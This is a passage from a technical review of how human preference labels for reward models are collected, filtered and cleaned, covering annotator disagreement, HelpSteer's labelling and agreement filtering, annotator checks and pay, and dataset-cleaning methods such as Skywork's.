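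Because errors appear in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length can be named as the cause of almost any disagreement, including one in which an annotator misread the prompt. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The definition of a contested pair also excludes many near-ties, which makes strong tastes look more common among disagreements than they are.

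Still, the table is a good reason not to treat every split vote as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) describes pairs with high disagreement as inconsistent supervision that models overfit to. Giving such pairs less weight would protect a model from mistakes, but the model would also learn less about length, format and refusals, where people's wishes differ most.

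### Contested pairs get large reward gaps

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs.

One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 on pairs that most of them called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. The model therefore scored the most divisive pairs more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

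Training reward models on every individual vote, which preserves the splits that majority labels hide, made them less confident about agreed and contested pairs alike, and no better at telling the two apart. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave its favoured response in agreed pairs fell from 79% to 67%. When one contested and one agreed pair are drawn at random, guessing identifies the contested one half the time. Choosing the pair with the smaller gap between the model's scores for the two responses was right only 44% to 49% of the time, whichever labels the model had trained on.

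These models matched only 65% to 68% of individual votes, so they may have been too weak to predict how a group would split on an unfamiliar pair. Even a better model couldn't distinguish two kinds of even split if it gave each response a single score. The gap between the scores would be zero if everyone found the responses equally good, and also if half the annotators loved one and half loved the other.

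A distributional reward model can represent the difference by predicting a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts a mean and a variance. It identified the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy on individual votes. Another version, which predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

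LLM judges also tend to pick a clear winner between two responses when human annotators disagree about which is better. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The researchers used their rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an LLM judge. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A model whose developer has a consistent policy of refusing such requests would lose points, however well it wrote.

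### Training on agreed and disputed pairs

If disputed labels contain less information, a developer might train only on pairs with high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with pairs of OpenAI summaries, a few of which have as many as 22 votes. In one pair, a clear summary of a post about dating a married man received all 22 votes against a garbled summary. In another, two similar summaries of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each.

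One study compared four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a selection matching the spread of agreement in the full dataset, and a random sample. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the selection matching the full spread was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

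The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
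| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs can succeed by relying on superficial cues. It learns finer distinctions from pairs that people find harder. They suggest generating and labelling the obvious pairs automatically, which would leave annotators free to work on the subtle ones.

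The advantage of the full spread is uncertain, however. The researchers report that the random sample had a similar mix of agreement levels, yet its correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, against 0.35 for the full spread. Differences that large evidently arise for reasons other than agreement. Averaged over the four qualities, the random sample did best (0.63), and the full spread tied with the highest-agreement set (0.57).

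Each reward model was then used to train a small summarisation policy. The model trained on the full spread of agreement levels again gave the best results before overfitting set in, and the low-agreement model gave the worst. With the high-agreement model, the policy did not improve on two of the three measures. All three were versions of ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between a summary and a human-written reference, so they are only a rough guide to which summaries readers would prefer.

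The poor result for low-agreement pairs is much more reliable, because it appears in every test. It also makes sense, since a vote close to 50–50 gives almost no information about which response is better. These pairs make a poor training set by themselves, but the experiment gives no reason to remove them from a larger mixture.

### Labels without a stable preference

The causes of disagreement discussed so far all involve annotators who have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have none, especially on questions of value. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times often had little relation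 to each other.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The classic evidence is that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences and non-attitudes from genuine preferences and from measurement artifacts, such as a rating by someone who didn't read the response. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen annotators where artifacts occur. They think methods for representing diverse values suit only genuine preferences.

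The Bradley-Terry model can represent some wavering. If someone chooses response A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference, which a modest reward gap represents exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the variation may instead depend on the wording of a prompt or the order of the responses, which a reward model shouldn't learn, and that a non-attitude has no underlying preference to estimate. Instability also matters when developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out.

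In PRISM, some people rated the same content more than once. Among 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated near-identical prompts, 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same response, and rating different responses differently is not inconsistent. The clearest cases of inconsistency are the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

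The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One constructed preference involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person rated both 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had used the type of content to help decide the classification, so this pattern doesn't independently support the categories. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

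PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so similar prompts were used to test whether wording changes people's ratings. Seven similar pairs were found, and three were judged to be equivalent requests. In 16.7% of the comparisons on those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

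The reactor pair is weaker evidence than it looks because its two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group may have seen a real difference between the requests. A pair of questions about reverse-engineering software is more convincing. Its averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. In the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, 7.9% of comparisons reversed that order by more than 15 points. One researcher decided, for every pair, whether the prompts were equivalent or one was more harmful.

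### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. Their filter doesn't use the wording test. Language models first assigned the prompts to themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

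inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that annotator's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew panels of five from all annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

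Compared with panels drawn from everyone, removing the less consistent half of annotators reversed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% appears to come from adding these two counts together (28 of 150). The paper also reports a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, but this is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

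Even 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately took 84% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can easily change the verdict. Some verdicts would also differ between two random halves of the annotators, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

The larger problem is that the ratio penalises annotators for making distinctions. Two annotators might rate five privacy prompts that range from a harmless question about school records to a request for a child's personal details. The first gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, and the second gives 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If the expected variance is 900 for both, their ratios are 0.01 and 1.36. The filter keeps the first annotator, who reacts to the topic, and may remove the second, who read each prompt more carefully.

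This could also explain the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret it as a sign that unstable judgments are biased towards lower harm ratings. But an annotator who rates everything on an alarming topic as harmful will have a low inconsistency ratio and a high average rating, while one who separates the dangerous requests from the innocent ones will have a higher ratio and a lower average.

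They respond to the worry about removing viewpoints mainly by arguing that inconsistency isn't specific to any identifiable group. In a model of 97 annotators, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so the filter is unlikely to remove a demographic group. But it clearly does select by opinion, because the half it keeps considers the prompts more harmful. Most differences in judgment don't follow demographic lines. Li and colleagues found that personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits.

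Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They found no separate group of bad annotators. Most people's ratings varied less within themes than chance would predict, and annotators' consistency fell along a continuum. They recommend reviewing flagged annotators before excluding them and acknowledge that strict thresholds can discard valid judgments. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

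The ratings in PluriHarms also seem to contain stable individual views. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators significantly improved predictions of their ratings, which would be impossible if those ratings were mostly noise. The repeated greetings in PRISM are good evidence that some labels express no preference, but the reversed verdicts in PluriHarms are not good evidence of this. Researchers could settle the question by asking the same 100 people to rate the same prompts again a few weeks later. If the lenient half gave the same answers, that would show the filter had been removing a point of view.

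## How human labelling is organised and checked

Unclear instructions and careless reading are easiest to fix while people are still labelling. Nvidia has documented its labelling projects in unusual detail. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how about 1,000 people rated individual responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) adds the direct comparisons that annotators made alongside those ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) covers a larger project with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

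### Recruiting and instructing annotators

Nvidia finds its annotators through labelling firms. Scale AI supplied all of them for both HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Candidates for HelpSteer took a training course and had to pass preliminary assignments, and HelpSteer2 largely kept that screening. HelpSteer2's annotators lived in the United States and weren't expected to know programming or languages other than English, so the team filtered out prompts that contained code or weren't in English.

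HelpSteer3-Preference included those prompts again by recruiting annotators who could judge them. Scale AI required annotators to have a relevant degree for the STEM subset and software engineering work experience for the code subset. A second firm, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for the 13-language multilingual subset.

Annotators also decide which pairs not to judge. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, they must flag and skip prompts that contain personal information, ask for medical, legal or financial advice, or request unsafe content. The resulting data therefore can't teach a reward model when to refuse, however carefully annotators label it. HelpSteer2 also excluded unsafe content, which helps explain why refusals on safety grounds caused none of the disagreements examined in that dataset.

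### From two responses to one label

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines illustrate the judging with an example pair of responses. The prompt asks for four actions that can increase oxygen emission, in a list marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, lettered d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen.

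An annotator first rates each of two responses on HelpSteer's five qualities, then compares them on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), where −1 and 1 mean "slightly better". Wang and colleagues left out zero, which would mean a tie, so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Annotators can also choose "neither response is valid", for example when both responses give a wrong answer to a question about the time in Singapore.

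The guidelines rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators may choose "slightly better" only if the responses don't differ on the first two criteria. "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other isn't, so the oxygen pair gets −3. If everything else is equal, annotators should prefer the shorter response. Such rules leave less room for interpretation, but they also make the labels reflect Nvidia's own standard. A reward model trained on these labels may learn to score shorter responses higher in close calls, even if the annotators had no such preference.

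Direct comparisons contain information that separate ratings don't. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A reward model trained on the comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 92.9% for one trained on pairs derived from the ratings.

The strength of a preference is also useful in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by its preference strength, from 1 to 3, which has the same effect as repeating strongly judged pairs. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, while adding a margin to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2, made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weighting also reduces the harm from labelling mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences.

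Finally, the annotator writes a reason, usually about four sentences long. A language model classified 61% of these reasons as discussing correctness and only 6% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators focused on substance. But people who have just read a list of approved criteria tend to cite those criteria, even if a friendly tone influenced them. The reasons didn't help with training. A model trained to write the reason before naming the winner scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%.

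### Review and exclusion

At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed every annotation, and the firm removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

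Meanwhile, Nvidia and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, for example on how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Finally, Nvidia dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings were still more than 2 points apart. The final dataset contains about half of all the annotations collected. The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa at each stage.

| Quality | First collected | After improvements and review | After final exclusions |
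|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every response was coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), which makes chance agreement high.

For the direct comparisons, the team also took the three most similar judgments, then averaged and rounded them. If the oxygen pair received −3, −3 and −2, its label would be −3. The team dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest judgments spanned more than 2 points, such as a pair with −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span 4 points. These two steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with −1, −1 and 1, raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118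 pairs.

### How filtering inflates agreement

These rules would raise kappa sharply even if the annotators had answered at random. If three people each chose one of the six ratings by rolling a die, their kappa would be 0. Dropping every pair whose ratings are more than 2 points apart would remove 72% of the pairs and raise kappa to about 0.83, because the three ratings for each remaining pair would nearly always fall on the same side of zero.

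Nvidia's team had to drop only 10% of pairs, so its annotators clearly weren't guessing. But the agreement score of 0.843 after filtering mostly reflects which pairs the filter kept. The raw score of 0.489 is the better estimate of how well two annotators agree.

The rule is also least strict with the pairs that have the most ratings. Any five ratings on this scale must include three on the same side of zero, and ratings on the same side are never more than 2 points apart, so a pair with five valid ratings always passes. If the ratings are −3, −3, −2, 3 and 3, the team keeps the first three and records that Response 1 is much better, although two of the five people rated it much worse.

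Wang and colleagues also tested whether the filter improves the reward model. The RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they put back the pairs with widely spread judgments, and to 92.3% when they also used every judgment instead of the closest three. RewardBench's labels come from elsewhere, so filtering the training data didn't guarantee a higher score. The filter probably helped a little, but the differences are small, and for each training run the team saved several versions of the model and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark moved the score by 0.4 points, which gives a sense of how much it varies.

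### Results with specialist annotators

HelpSteer3-Preference uses almost the same exclusion rules, but a single vote for "neither response is valid" removes the pair. Kappa after exclusions is between 0.894 and 0.897 for the three subsets that Scale AI labelled and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues attribute this high agreement to recruitment, quality control and filtering, but filtering alone would have produced high figures.

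Annotators at the two labelling firms used the scale differently. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, near −2 or 2, whereas Translated's ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If annotator training explains the difference, a loss weighted by preference strength gives Scale AI's pairs more influence than Translated's for the same difference in quality.

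The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the dataset and on two older datasets. The pair counts for the Nvidia datasets include near-ties that were left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
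| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | about 77,000 | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Training on the STEM specialists' pairs worked about as well as training on nearly four times as many general pairs. This is encouraging for specialist labels, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the value of expertise. The model trained on the code annotators' labels scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, but that score may understate the quality of the labels. The annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks' coding questions test only correctness.

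Adding the multilingual pairs to the other three subsets lowered both scores, another case of mixed sources giving a model conflicting training signals. The English-only model relied much more on response length than the multilingual model did. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% when the wrong response became longer than the right one, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the English-only model worked better for reinforcement learning, raising a policy's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual model.

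### More labels per pair or more pairs

Suppose each annotator picks the better response 75% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

With five annotators it is 0.90. But repeated labels use up budget that could go to more pairs. Random label flips at rate e multiply the observed preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, and the number of pairs needed to detect a small effect grows with the inverse square of that factor. N noisy pairs are therefore worth about N(1 − 2e)² error-free ones. The table applies this to a budget of 30,000 labels.

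| Labels per pair | Pairs | Correct after majority vote | Equivalent error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 84% | 4,700 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 90% | 3,800 |

By this measure, a developer should collect one label per pair and as many pairs as possible. The calculation is most accurate for features that only slightly change which response people prefer. It also assumes that varied prompts are available and that the model doesn't memorise individual wrong labels.

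A developer still needs some repeated labels to measure agreement, find unreliable annotators and recognise contested pairs. They are also useful for a gold set, where accuracy matters more than size. HelpSteer2 adds annotators only after a disagreement, which is a sensible compromise because it costs about a third less than collecting five labels every time.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, which has repeated labels for each response, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts and used stronger models to write the responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the extra labels.

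Majority votes are less useful when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a confident tone hides a factual mistake. A single annotator is then right 75% of the time on average, a majority of three 81%, and a majority of five 83%. With many more labels per pair, accuracy falls towards 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading pairs.

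The best argument for specialists is that generalists may share a misconception, which adding more generalists cannot correct. If errors are independent, one specialist who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of five generalists who are each right 75% of the time, and so is worth up to five times the price per label. Scale AI takes required expertise into account when it sets pay. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist annotators in 2025 despite having the strongest language models, and infer that such labels remain valuable.

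### Scoring separate qualities first

Annotators may agree more if they judge specific qualities before making an overall choice. To test this, Quan split 200 pairs of creative texts at random into two groups. Three annotators chose the better text directly in one group, and in the other they first scored five qualities: fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. Agreement on the individual qualities was clearly higher than on the direct overall choice. Scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall choice by about 5 percentage points. It slowed annotators by only about 10%, since they spent most of their time reading.

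If the effect is real, the extra scoring is good value. If agreement between two annotators rises from 70% to 75%, and their errors are independent and equally common, each annotator's accuracy rises from about 82% to 85%. A majority of three would reach 91% without the extra scoring, but at three times the cost. But the evidence is weak, because with around 100 pairs per group, a 5-point difference is only about one standard error. Annotators might also agree more because the list makes them weigh the same things, which helps only if the list contains what users care about.

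### Checking annotators with repeated pairs

Labelling firms often have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works poorly for preferences because a careful annotator can legitimately disagree with the expert. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator prefers response A with probability p and the expert does so with probability q, then

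probability of agreement = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

When both probabilities are 0.7, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to check about 10,000 pairs to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, which make the task easier. Liu and colleagues calculated that an ideal inspector, who knew what share of people preferred each response, would need between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four datasets they tested. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean re-checking a large share of the work, and a firm with enough experts to do so might as well have them label the pairs.

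Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often the two answers match. The probability of a match is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is how often even a careful annotator changes their answer. If δ is 0.1, the two annotators in the example give matching answers 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them. The method doesn't penalise minority opinions, whereas Scale AI's practice of removing people who often disagree with others may. Because the repeated pairs are identical, the method also doesn't count careful distinctions between similar prompts as inconsistency.

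Repeating pairs to check an annotator's consistency detects only random answers. An annotator who always picks the longer response will match their earlier answers perfectly without reading a word, and one who recognises a repeated pair can give the same answer again. Expert checks are still needed to catch consistent mistakes, and they work best on pairs with a clear right answer.

### Paying for careful work

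Liu and colleagues also ask how a company should use these checks to set pay. A threshold bonus gives annotators a fixed extra sum if they pass, while linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The researchers compare both with an ideal case in which the company can observe quality directly.

With n checks per annotator, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half under a threshold bonus. The rates differ because annotators dislike risk. A careful annotator can miss the threshold through bad luck and lose the whole bonus, so the company has to compensate annotators for that risk. Under linear pay, one unlucky check costs the annotator very little. If annotators didn't mind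 risk, linear pay would achieve the ideal with any number of checks.

These results come from proofs and from simulations that use existing datasets and assumed costs of effort, so they don't show how paid annotators would behave. Pay that rises linearly with consistency would also reward annotators who followed a simple rule instead of using their judgment.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

The easiest shortcut for an annotator is to ask a language model. HelpSteer3's guidelines make this tempting because they ask for 50 to 250 words of explanation for each response, plus a reason for the final choice. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to check facts with search engines but prohibited AI tools, and both labelling firms took measures to prevent their use. The paper doesn't report how often annotators broke the rule.

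Even moderate chatbot use by annotators would undermine repeated labels. If two of three annotators copy the same chatbot's choice, they outvote the third, so the majority label is only as accurate as the chatbot, though it would still be recorded as human.

If annotators copied their answers from the same chatbot, the usual checks would make their work look better. They would agree with one another, which raises kappa, and they would usually match their own earlier answers, which earns them more under linear pay. A better test would be to include pairs that chatbots are known to get wrong and look for annotators who make the same mistakes.

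## Cleaning existing preference datasets

Most developers who build a preference mixture start from datasets that other people have labelled. They usually can't ask the original annotators to look again, so they clean the data with rules and other models. Deleting pairs with an empty response requires no judgement, but deleting or reversing a label because a reward model disagrees with it requires a lot, and the result depends on how good that reward model is.

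### Unusable pairs and poor prompts

The first pass removes pairs that can't express a preference, such as those with missing text, identical responses or equal ratings. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Some developers also drop near-ties. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, Anthropic did this in the 2022 project that produced HH-RLHF, keeping only comparisons where annotators expressed more than the weakest preference. It seems plausible that about a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, in which case dropping near-ties still left many errors.

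A well-formed preference pair can still be useless because of its prompt. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels didn't match the preferences of most of six reward models. Many of the prompts were bare greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions without any product data. Responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, so reversing the label doesn't make the pair useful.

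Developers find poor prompts in bulk by having a language model grade them. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to rate prompts from very poor to excellent and to record their subject and difficulty. The model rated 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts average or worse, compared with less than a quarter in each of four other datasets.

A cheaper score compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt:

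instruction-following difficulty = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone.

Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. A ratio above 1 means the prompt makes the response harder to predict, a sign that the response may not answer the prompt.

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods, including this score, on four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, continued with DPO, and scored the policy's responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. Filtering by the ratio for chosen responses lowered the average reward on all four datasets. Keeping only the 6,000 prompts to which a tagging model had given the most labels raised it on three, though only barely on HelpSteer2.

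### Dropping or flipping disputed labels

To check the labels themselves, developers have another model score both responses and treat a label as suspect if the rejected response scores higher. The checker can be an LLM judge, a committee of existing reward models, or reward models trained on the same dataset, as in the preference-strength experiment with HH-RLHF. When Yeh and Li used reward models trained on the same dataset, they treated the pairs with the lowest average reward gaps as suspect. The table shows the policies' average scores after Yeh and Li dropped suspect pairs or flipped their labels.

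| Checker and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Models trained on the dataset, drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the dataset, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six reward models, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
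| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Flipping improves a group of suspect labels only if more than half of them are wrong, and it adds little information unless nearly all of them are. By the earlier formula, N pairs with error rate e are worth about N(1 − 2e)² error-free ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people agreed with 57% of the flipped labels when a first-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters was used to choose which to flip, so 100 of those pairs are worth about 2 error-free ones. People agreed with 92% when two of the team's later reward models were used together, so 100 of those pairs are worth about 71.

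This assumes that one response is better. If both give harmful advice, neither label is right and the only fix is to drop the pair. Yeh and Li argue that committees do well because they are more likely than a single judge to remove such pairs. But if each model picks at random, a committee would remove fewer of them, since a single judge rejects the label half the time and at least four of six models reject it only 34% of the time. Committees more likely do well because their members' individual errors partly cancel.

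Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. Dropping a pair only when all six models reject its label removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule gave an average score of 3.27, about half the score without cleaning, while the majority rule raised the score by a third. The training runs probably varied a great deal. Across five base models, the majority rule raised the average score every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only half of the cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

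How much of a dataset to remove depends on how many labels are wrong and how well the checker finds them. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best, but their own results show that this is too general. When they dropped the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest reward gaps, the average score fell steadily, from 4.11 for the full dataset to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed.

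### How Skywork selected 80,000 pairs

To build the 2024 Skywork-Reward dataset, Liu and colleagues began with about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% of the pairs came from four Magpie datasets, and the team worried that these would dilute the influence of the other three.

Each Magpie pair came with ArmoRM's scores for both responses, and the team ranked the pairs by their average score. This favours pairs in which both responses are good, however small the difference between them. The team then corrected the scores by hand, because ArmoRM had favoured text from the smallest Llama model. They kept the top 30% of mathematics pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.

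| Magpie dataset | Model that wrote the responses | Amount subtracted | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 50,000 | 27,785 |
| Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 98,000 | 29,682 |
| Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B | 0.05 | 98,000 | 2,030 |
| Air | Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 98,000 | 42 |

ArmoRM's scores lie so close together that even a small correction, subtracting 0.1, eliminated nearly the whole Air dataset. Liu and colleagues say that the adjustment worked in practice and that they didn't look for the best values. They assumed that larger models write better responses, which is usually true, but ArmoRM may have been right to score some of the smaller model's responses highly.

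The quotas also changed the balance of subjects. They imply that mathematics rose from about 29% of the Magpie pairs to 50%. The final dataset has 81,973 pairs, of which 73% come from Magpie. The rest are 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, 6,709 safety pairs from WildGuardMix, and 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, whose rejected responses look polished but contain specific errors.

The team chose the safety pairs in two stages. An early reward model, trained on the other sources, ranked most of the ordinary safety pairs correctly, so the team dropped these as uninformative. The remaining pairs were adversarial, with prompts written to be hard to classify as harmful or benign. Training on all of them reduced general performance more than it improved safety. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of performance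 elsewhere.

A pair that the model already ranks correctly can still improve it, because the loss continues to widen a small gap between the two scores. When the gap is 0.5 in the right direction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.38. When the model ranks a pair wrongly by 2, the magnitude is 0.88, so the second stage removed the pairs that would have changed the model most. Some of those pairs may have been mislabeled, since a simple rule had produced the labels. Others may have been the disguised requests that a safety dataset most needs. Liu and colleagues don't report which were more common.

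### Did the smaller dataset win because it was cleaner?

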